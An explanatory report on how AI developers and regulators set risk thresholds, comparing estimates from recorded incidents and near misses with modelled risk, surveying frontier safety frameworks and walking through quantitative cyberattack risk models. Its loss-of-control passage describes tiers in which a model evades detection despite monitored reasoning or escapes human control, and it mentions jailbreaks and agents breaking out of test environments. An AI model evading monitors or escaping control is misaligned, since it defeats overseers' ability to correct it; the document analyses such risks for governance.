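# Setting AI risk thresholds from recorded near misses or from modelled risk

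## What a risk threshold is and what evidence can support it

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. If an activity's estimated risk exceeds the limit, the activity may not go ahead until someone reduces the risk. Regulators of dangerous technologies have used such limits for decades, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected examples from several industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year.

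Like airlines and power companies, developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) have to decide how much risk is too much and how to tell whether a particular system exceeds that limit. Evidence can come from analysing how harm might happen or from records of what has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. The two can lead to very different conclusions about the same activity.

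Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that states in advance which findings about a model require the company to act. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. When a model reaches a threshold in one of these policies, the developer typically has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft and restrict what users can get the model to do. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Companies first published these policies voluntarily, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier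 developers to publish one.

### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and risk tiers

Few of these frameworks contain a risk threshold in the strict sense. Koessler and colleagues give an example of one for AI: the probability of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This limits the increase rather than the total because cybercrime existed before AI. They did not specify X or Y, and companies have mostly not specified probabilities either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of the published policies, found that one framework defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but attached no probability to it.

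Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold names something that a model can do, and a model that can do it needs extra safeguards, whether or not anyone has estimated the risk that follows. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry once it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A laboratory can test for that. It cannot test for the number of attacks that would result, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what else they would need, and how well society has prepared. Ease of measurement is a large part of the appeal, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own body. (Some laws use a cruder stand-in, the amount of computation that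 went into training. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations.)

Risk tiers are ranked levels of risk, each with its own required safeguards, and thresholds are the borders between them. British nuclear regulation has two thresholds and therefore three tiers. The upper threshold is the one in ten thousand mentioned above, and the lower is one in a million per plant-year, below which the regulator considers the risk broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

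AI tiers have the same structure, but most of the boundaries between them are defined by capability. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for cyberattack. A Tier 1 model offers no more than public sources do, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from attacking at scale. A Tier 3 model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. OpenAI says the tier system incorporates risk estimates, but the tier descriptions contain no probabilities. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, developers should define tiers by capability and may add risk estimates.

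Thresholds are not always labelled correctly. As Koessler and colleagues noticed, OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what were plainly capability thresholds. A threshold is a risk threshold if it specifies a harm and its probability.

### Putting a number on risk

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk figure means little without a time period. For an activity that never stops, a risk of one in a million per hour is 8,760 times as high as one in a million per year. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months as a convenient period for AI because it fits the business year. But they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an attack that a model helped to bring about could fall outside that period.

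It also matters whether the figure describes the system's risk before or after safeguards. A decision to release a model should be based on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model whose residual risk exceeds the acceptable level cannot be deployed until further safeguards have reduced that risk enough.

Most kinds of harm vary in size. A cyberattack, for example, may cost a thousand dollars or ten billion. A full description of the risk therefore lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. To apply a threshold, people need a way to reduce that list to a figure they can compare with a limit.

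One way is expected harm, the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If outcome 1 has probability p₁ and does damage d₁, and so on through n outcomes, then

expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Defining risk as expected, or average, harm is convenient because expected harms from different sources add up. But TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, written for engineering students, explains that the total does not show whether the harm comes from many small accidents or a few very large ones. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) calls the average a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk and prefers to describe a risk by the chances that losses exceed different levels.

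Each of those chances is an exceedance probability, the chance that harm in a period exceeds a stated amount, for example that more than 1,000 people die in a year. Plotting this chance for every amount gives a curve. For deaths, engineers usually draw the curve as an F/N diagram, with the number of fatalities N along the bottom and their frequency F up the side. A regulator can draw the limit on the same diagram as a line that the curve must stay under. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators who limit fatalities seem to prefer several pairs of probability and severity to a single average.

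Expected harm describes the expected case, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The worst case is the most harmful outcome considered, whatever its probability. A dangerous but well-run plant harms nobody in most years, so neither case is a forecast of an ordinary year. The worst case can bankrupt a company that has set aside only enough money to cover its average loss. A regulator who looks only at the worst case can justify forbidding nearly anything, since almost any activity could lead to a disaster through some chain of events. The expected case is an especially poor guide when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, meaning that very large harms are likely enough to make up much of the average.

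AI frameworks have tended to focus on the worst case. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of capability thresholds, even those paired with a harm scenario. OpenAI, however, now reports that it estimates both probability and severity for cyberattack, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

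### Incidents, near misses and the two kinds of estimate

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not, because a safeguard worked or people were lucky. The European Commission similarly defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

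Whether an event counts as a near miss depends on which harm is being counted. Suppose that an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and copies patient files, and an administrator cuts it off before it reaches the pumps that dispense drugs. Someone counting data thefts would record an incident, while someone counting deaths would record a near miss. Two accurate databases can therefore disagree about the number of near misses if they track different harms. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a coarser distinction, between actual harms ("AI incidents") and potential dangers ("AI hazards").

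A count of events also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of use the count covers. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand uses but might not be in a billion. Aviation measures exposure in flight-hours and the nuclear industry in reactor-years. For AI, the unit might be agent runs or total years of operation across systems. Dividing events by exposure gives a rate, which a regulator can compare with a threshold. At aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century.

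A recorded estimate is a risk figure calculated from observed incidents and near misses and their exposure. Its great strength is that it includes whatever went wrong, even failures nobody had imagined, but it gives very little information about harms too rare to have happened yet or systems too new to have been used much.

A modelled estimate starts from scenarios, test results and expert judgement. In the simplest version, an analyst lists the steps that could lead to a harm, estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities. This approach can cover harms without any precedent, but the answer depends on assumptions that events may never have tested. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company that wants a low figure has room to pick assumptions that produce one.

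Aviation can rely on its incident record because the industry has long experience and understands how its machines fail. Frontier AI developers have little of either, so for severe harms most estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues consider less reliable than incident data. Developers who sign up to the European Commission's text commit to modelling how a risk could materialise and estimating its probability and severity. The text also lists reviewing historical incident data as one method of gathering evidence.

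### Two risks with the same average

Suppose risk A has a one in ten chance each year of killing 10 people, and risk B has a one in a million chance each year of killing a million. Multiplying probability by deaths gives both an expected harm of one death a year (0.1 × 10 for A and 0.000001 × 1,000,000 for B), even though A is 100,000 times as likely and B would kill 100,000 times as many people.

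| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case in a year | 10 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |
| Chance of more than 5 deaths in a year | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 deaths in a year | 0 | 0.0001% |
| Average number of events in 20 years | 2 | 0.00002 |
| Chance of no event in 20 years | 12% | 99.998% |

The bottom row is the chance of a year without the event raised to the twentieth power, which is 0.9²⁰ for A and 0.999999²⁰ for B. Someone who kept perfect records for those 20 years would see A about twice and could roughly estimate its rate. The same records would almost certainly contain no instance of B, as they would if B's probability were one in a billion or zero. The record-keeper would have to wait about 693,000 years for an even chance of seeing B.

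Near misses help in assessing a risk only if they happen often enough to appear in the records. Suppose B's disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, and safeguards or luck stop 999 of every 1,000 events that could have caused it. Such events then happen once in a thousand years on average, so 20 years of records have a 98% chance of containing none. If safeguards or luck instead stop all but one in 100,000, the records should show about two near misses, which is enough to reveal that something is wrong. But getting from two near misses to a risk of one in a million a year requires the figure of one in 100,000, which would itself have to be a modelled estimate.

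A regulator that sets a threshold as a limit on expected harm must treat A and B the same. It would allow both under a cap of two expected deaths a year and forbid both under a cap of half a death.

A limit on exceedance probability does distinguish A from B, but which comes out worse depends on the amount of harm the regulator picks. A is 100,000 times as likely as B to cause more than five deaths, but only B can cause more than 1,000. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. B would just meet the most lenient of these limits and fail all the stricter ones.

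A threshold based on recorded events reverses that order. A rule that halts an activity after its first fatal event would have an 88% chance of stopping A within 20 years and a 0.002% chance of stopping B, and it would stop B only after a million people had died.

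## Deciding how much harm is too much

Setting a risk threshold means choosing a severity of harm, such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and how probable that harm may be before the activity must stop. Data can inform both choices but cannot settle them. An engineer might estimate that a plant has a one in 5,000 chance of a serious accident each year, but whether that is too high depends on what people gain from the plant, who would get hurt and what the alternatives are. Most AI developers have described the harm they want to prevent without specifying a probability.

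### The harms that developers name

OpenAI has published two different levels of harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In the company's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

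An incident that killed 500 people and injured nobody else would reach ten times the threshold in the legal document but fall well below the one in OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI says it set its threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms.

Records contain little evidence about very rare harms, so a developer that sets a high severity threshold has to rely more on modelling. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before anyone has suffered them.

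OpenAI refers to probability only in words. The legal document covers risks that are "foreseeable and material". Under the Preparedness Framework, the company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The fifth criterion is plausibility, which OpenAI defines as being able to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. Such a pathway can exist whether the probability is one in ten or one in ten billion, so the criterion excludes harms that could not happen but doesn't set a minimum probability.

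SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management, collected similar choices by other companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It has no equivalent for loss of control. Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind's 2025 text refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". The company set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory.

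Some of the numerical limits that companies have considered apply to a model's test scores rather than to the probability of harm. For example, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

### How OpenAI decides without a probability

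A developer that hasn't set a tolerated probability of harm needs another way to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI gathers evidence, compares the model with a set of risk tiers and then makes a judgement.

OpenAI's legal framework lists evidence for both modelled and recorded estimates. Modelled estimates can draw on tests of the model, outside research, literature reviews, market analyses and expert advice. Lessons from models already in use, monitoring after release and investigations of any serious incidents support recorded estimates. OpenAI does not specify how much weight each source gets, and describes the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

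For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks reliably but deceives people only in narrow situations where a tester has heavily prompted it to. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even when overseers monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably establish whether it is escaping human control. OpenAI regards most of this scale as exploratory. The upper tiers mainly describe what a model could do if it tried, and give little information about how often it would try. Records of ordinary use could help estimate that frequency, which matters because a model that attempts something forbidden once in a thousand runs poses a different risk from one that attempts it once in a billion.

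For biological, chemical and cyber threats, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. High capabilities significantly increase an existing kind of risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that has them. Critical capabilities create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and require safeguards during development as well. The 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It warns that a Critical biological capability could cause millions of deaths, but does not estimate how likely that would be.

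OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better prompts or attach better tools.

OpenAI applied this rule in 2026 to Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. This confirmed the precautionary assumption the company had made three and a half weeks earlier.

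Even so, nobody can rule out a capability with complete certainty, so OpenAI has to decide how small the remaining chance must be. An outsider reading the framework cannot tell whether that limit is, say, 5% or 0.1%. The rule also doesn't specify how much harm would follow if the model did have the capability.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The thresholds would limit how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A common measure would make companies easier to compare. But perplexity is even further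 removed from harm than a test of hacking skill, so someone would still have to work out how much danger each level represents.

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's code of practice has more detailed rules. Companies that sign it must describe and justify how they will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and may go ahead with the model only if they judge that they are. Otherwise they must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

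Under Measure 4.1, signatories define tiers for each risk they identify. The tiers describe capabilities and must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Companies can use other criteria instead of tiers for some risks, but not for the four that the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's public framework, which serves as its summary under the code, lists no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

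Measure 3.4 requires estimates of probability and severity, which can be numbers, labels such as "moderate", or pairs of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". One company might call a probability of one in five unlikely, while another reserves the word for one in 5,000. If both also write "high impact", their assessments will look identical despite a thousandfold difference in probability. The code does not set a maximum probability that would make the companies reveal this difference.

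The code requires companies to build a safety margin into the decision. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out its full abilities and for people getting round the safeguards. It must also allow for uncertainty in the assessment itself, judged, for example, by how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that had repeatedly underestimated its models would therefore have reason to leave a wider margin. The record is useful here even if it contains no disasters, because a company can check how far off its forecasts of smaller events were.

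Reviewing historical incident data is optional under Measure 3.1, which lists it alongside forecasts and expert interviews. Near misses have several roles elsewhere in the code:

- Companies must take information about near misses into account when they list the risks that a model could pose.
- A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its framework early, if it suggests that the risks of one of its models are unacceptable. Without such a trigger, reassessment is due every 12 months.
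- A near miss involving the model, or a similar one, can require the company to update the report in which it justified the model's risks.

Near misses should therefore inform the risk estimate, but the code contains no method for converting a count of near misses into a probability. A company could record ten in a year, reassess its framework after each one and still describe the risk as "unlikely".

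### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed check of whether companies have said what risk they will accept. Its researchers scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for addressing it in part and 100% for meeting the highest standard. The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by importance. Two people divided up the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all the results.

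Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%. Its lowest score across the four parts would have been 39%, for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a tolerance.

Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The rest were mostly below 10%. The companies did noticeably better at describing an unacceptable harm, for which Meta scored 75% and OpenAI and xAI at least 50%. The totals were low because no company combined a severity with a probability, and the highest score for attempting it was 10%. No company documented how it had arrived at a tolerance, and almost none mentioned asking outsiders what level of risk they would accept.

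The percentages should be read with some caution. The researchers admit that reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague sentence deserves 25% or 50%. They scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a company earned nothing for good practices it left out and could earn a lot for an empty promise. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A company would lose marks for having no numerical tolerance, even if it was careful and considered such numbers misleading. These problems do not affect the finding that probabilities are absent, which anyone can confirm by reading the frameworks.

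Some of the documents have changed since SaferAI scored them. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, under which Anthropic would pause training of more capable models if it lacked the required safeguards. Anthropic introduced version 3 in February 2026, with regular Risk Reports and a published safety roadmap. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's legal framework is also newer than the text SaferAI examined, but its sections on risk do not specify a probability that would be too high.

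### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure came partly from accident records. The US Federal Aviation Administration explained the reasoning in its guidance on the design of aircraft systems. Serious accidents had historically happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. That made one in ten million per flight-hour a reasonable ceiling for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the ceiling equally:

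(1 in 1,000,000) × (1 in 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The accident rate came from records, but the figure of 100 ways of failing was an assumption. Anyone setting a limit for AI would need to divide it in a similar way, because a model could contribute to disaster through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or its own uncontrolled behaviour. If the risk from each of these three were just within the limit meant for the total, the total would be about three times the limit.

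The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to break down. A hundred reactors at exactly that level would average one such accident a century. Core damage does not necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material. The benchmark is therefore a stand-in for public harm, much like a capability threshold in AI, but regulators attached a probability to it. An AI developer could do the same for an event such as an agent breaking out of its restricted test environment.

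| | Harm or event | Highest tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| OpenAI's legal framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Not stated |
| OpenAI's own policy | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not stated |
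| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage through misuse | Not stated |

Aviation looks 100,000 times as strict as nuclear power mostly because the two use different units. An aircraft that flew continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would have about a one in 114,000 chance of any particular catastrophic failure. If there were 100 possible kinds, the chance of at least one would be about one in 1,140.

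AI has no obvious unit for expressing risk, comparable to the flight-hour in aviation or the reactor-year in nuclear power. A limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry, and this choice greatly affects how strict the limit is. If twelve companies each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one doing so would be about one in 830 per year. If the public would accept one in 10,000 per year from the whole industry, each company would have to stay below about one in 120,000.

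### Whether AI developers should adopt such numbers

One argument for a numerical limit is that companies already accept some level of risk, whether or not they state it. A company that releases a model has accepted whatever risk its safeguards don't remove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that outsiders can hardly scrutinise that level while it stays implicit. A published number would also make it obvious when a company had relaxed its standards.

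A limit would help engineers too, because it determines how good the safeguards have to be. If a model without safeguards has a 1% chance per year of enabling an attack that kills more than 50 people, and the limit is 0.01%, the safeguards must cut the risk by 99%. Without the limit, engineers could not tell whether a 90% cut would be enough. SaferAI found no company with a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

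Numerical limits would also help prevent a gradual loosening across the industry. SaferAI found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let each company take its competitors' practices into account. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if another developer had already released an equally dangerous one without equivalent safeguards. That may be true of each release, but the increases can add up. If the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and ten companies in turn release models that each add 0.1 percentage points, the chance doubles to 2%, even though each company can truthfully say it added little compared with the existing risk. A limit on the total risk, or on the increase since a fixed date, would prevent this.

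Developers usually reply that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough. Cohere came close to saying this when it excluded nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI from its framework, arguing that studies of how likely such capabilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". OpenAI has raised a related difficulty about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it calls them a goal but doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

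Uncertainty is a serious objection to setting thresholds from modelled risk. Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly probability of a disaster at one in 100,000 but could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The true figure might be anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 1,000. If the limit is one in 10,000, the analyst does not know whether the system passes. A company that wants to release the model can still point to the central estimate, which is a tenth of the limit, and its apparent precision may persuade people who would have questioned a vaguer claim.

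But poor estimates do not by themselves justify ignoring a risk. When evidence was weak, Cohere left risks out of its framework, whereas OpenAI, in Astra's case, assumed the worse possibility. A regulator could apply OpenAI's approach to probabilities by requiring the upper end of the estimated range to be below the limit. Because its risk could be as high as one in 1,000, the system in the example would then fail until its developer produced better evidence or stronger safeguards. The drawback is that some harmless systems would also fail because nobody had studied them enough.

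The objection also applies more to measuring a risk than to deciding how much of it to accept. A company can commit to a limit of one in 10,000 before it knows how to show that a model meets the limit. The limit would be hard to enforce at first, but people could at least argue about whether it was right. OpenAI already estimates probabilities for most of its risk categories, so the difficulty of doing so cannot fully explain why it has not published a limit.

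In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. The final decision then doesn't rest directly on unreliable risk estimates, and outsiders can still examine the basis for the capability thresholds. This approach depends on companies stating how much risk they will tolerate, and none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment had stated this as a probability.

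## Estimating risk with a model

Developers have few or no records of the worst harms that AI could cause, so they usually have to estimate the risk from a risk model, which describes how the harm could happen.

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty, since they could not wait for reactors to melt down before estimating how often meltdowns would happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a single failure and follows what happens next, depending on whether each safety system works. With both methods, engineers estimate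 the probabilities of the smaller events and combine them. The general approach, probabilistic risk assessment, had gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025).

Risk modelling suits machines whose possible failures engineers can list in advance. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for almost anything. In its code, the European Commission tells developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Commission does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on any.

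### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to know how likely criminals are to cause more than $1 billion of damage with a single cyberattack. The modeller first chooses a scenario, which specifies the attackers, their targets, their method and the unit of harm. Here, criminal groups attack large companies and harm is measured in dollars.

The modeller then splits the attack into steps that must all succeed. Say there are three, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and criminals make 100 attempts a year. Each probability assumes that the attackers have completed the steps before it. Then

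successful attacks per year = 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1

or one every ten years on average.

Damage varies from one successful attack to the next, so it needs a distribution. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the damage follows the familiar bell curve. If the median is $50 million and the standard deviation of the logarithm (sigma) is 2, then

mean damage = $50 million × e^(2²/2) ≈ $369 million

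The mean damage is more than seven times the median because a few attacks cost far more than the rest. About 6.7% of successful attacks cost more than $1 billion, and they account for roughly 69% of the average damage. Multiplying 0.1 attacks a year by 6.7% gives a yearly chance of about 0.67% of an attack that costs more than $1 billion. Expected damage is about $37 million a year.

To estimate how much risk AI adds, the modeller changes the inputs that AI would affect and recalculates the risk. Suppose AI raises the number of attempts to 150 and the chance of completing the second step to 30%.

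| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of completing step 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of completing step 2 | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of completing step 3 | 5% | 5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Expected damage per year | $37 million | $83 million |
| Yearly chance of an attack above $1 billion | 0.67% | 1.5% |

Two of the inputs have grown by half, and the risk has more than doubled. A threshold that allowed AI to add at most half a percentage point to the chance of a billion-dollar attack would rule out this system.

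So far the inputs have been single numbers, but a modeller rarely knows that a probability is exactly 0.2. It might be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, with some values more plausible than others. Modellers handle this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The average result is the expected harm. If the computer also draws the number of successful attacks and the damage from each, the exceedance probability is the share of simulated years with an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

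### From test scores to probabilities

Estimating how much AI adds to the risk is the hardest part, because laboratories measure how well AI models do on tests, but a risk model requires the probability that a criminal will succeed. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, the organisation that rated the safety frameworks, has led several attempts to link test scores to that probability.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates and uses malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five exercises from Cybench, a standard set of 40 hacking problems. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half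 hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest problem its AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per exercise to make their estimates, discuss them and revise them.

The experts thought models available in early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest problems would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only seven experts completed the workshop, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question.

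Much of the spread in the higher estimate came from a split between two discussion groups. For the fourth exercise, final estimates in one group ranged from 55% to 60%, while the two members of the other group who answered both gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that had it. The second group replied that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware involves many messy problems at once. They also thought that few criminals know how to use AI well. Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the experts disagreed about what a good score means outside the test.

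### Nine models of cyberattack

The same organisation then modelled whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, for threats ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help with. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

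The researchers estimated the risk without AI using figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals had widely adopted AI. They then linked each input to a score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how the inputs would change as scores rose, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. The experts discussed the results in a workshop and then estimated again.

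Each of the nine experts had to make 50 such estimates per round for a single risk model, so they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

With the best AI scores of October 2025, the estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur email fraud increased the most. Estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both sets. (The "best AI" here solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so these figures predate systems like Astra.)

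Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. Part of the fall was a statistical artifact. Some of the ranges for the risk without AI were very lopsided, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average.

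The researchers compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human estimates of the total increase in risk were in places more than ten times as high. Eight of the nine risk models depend on simulated experts, and this was the only scenario where the researchers could compare them with people.

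Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help to rank risks and show where defences would do most good. The numbers would also be awkward to compare with a limit on exceedance probability, because the simulation shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. In the worked example above, average damage is $37 million a year, so someone certain of every input would see no chance that the average exceeds $1 billion. The chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage would still be 0.67%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme losses hard to judge and recommend modelling them separately.

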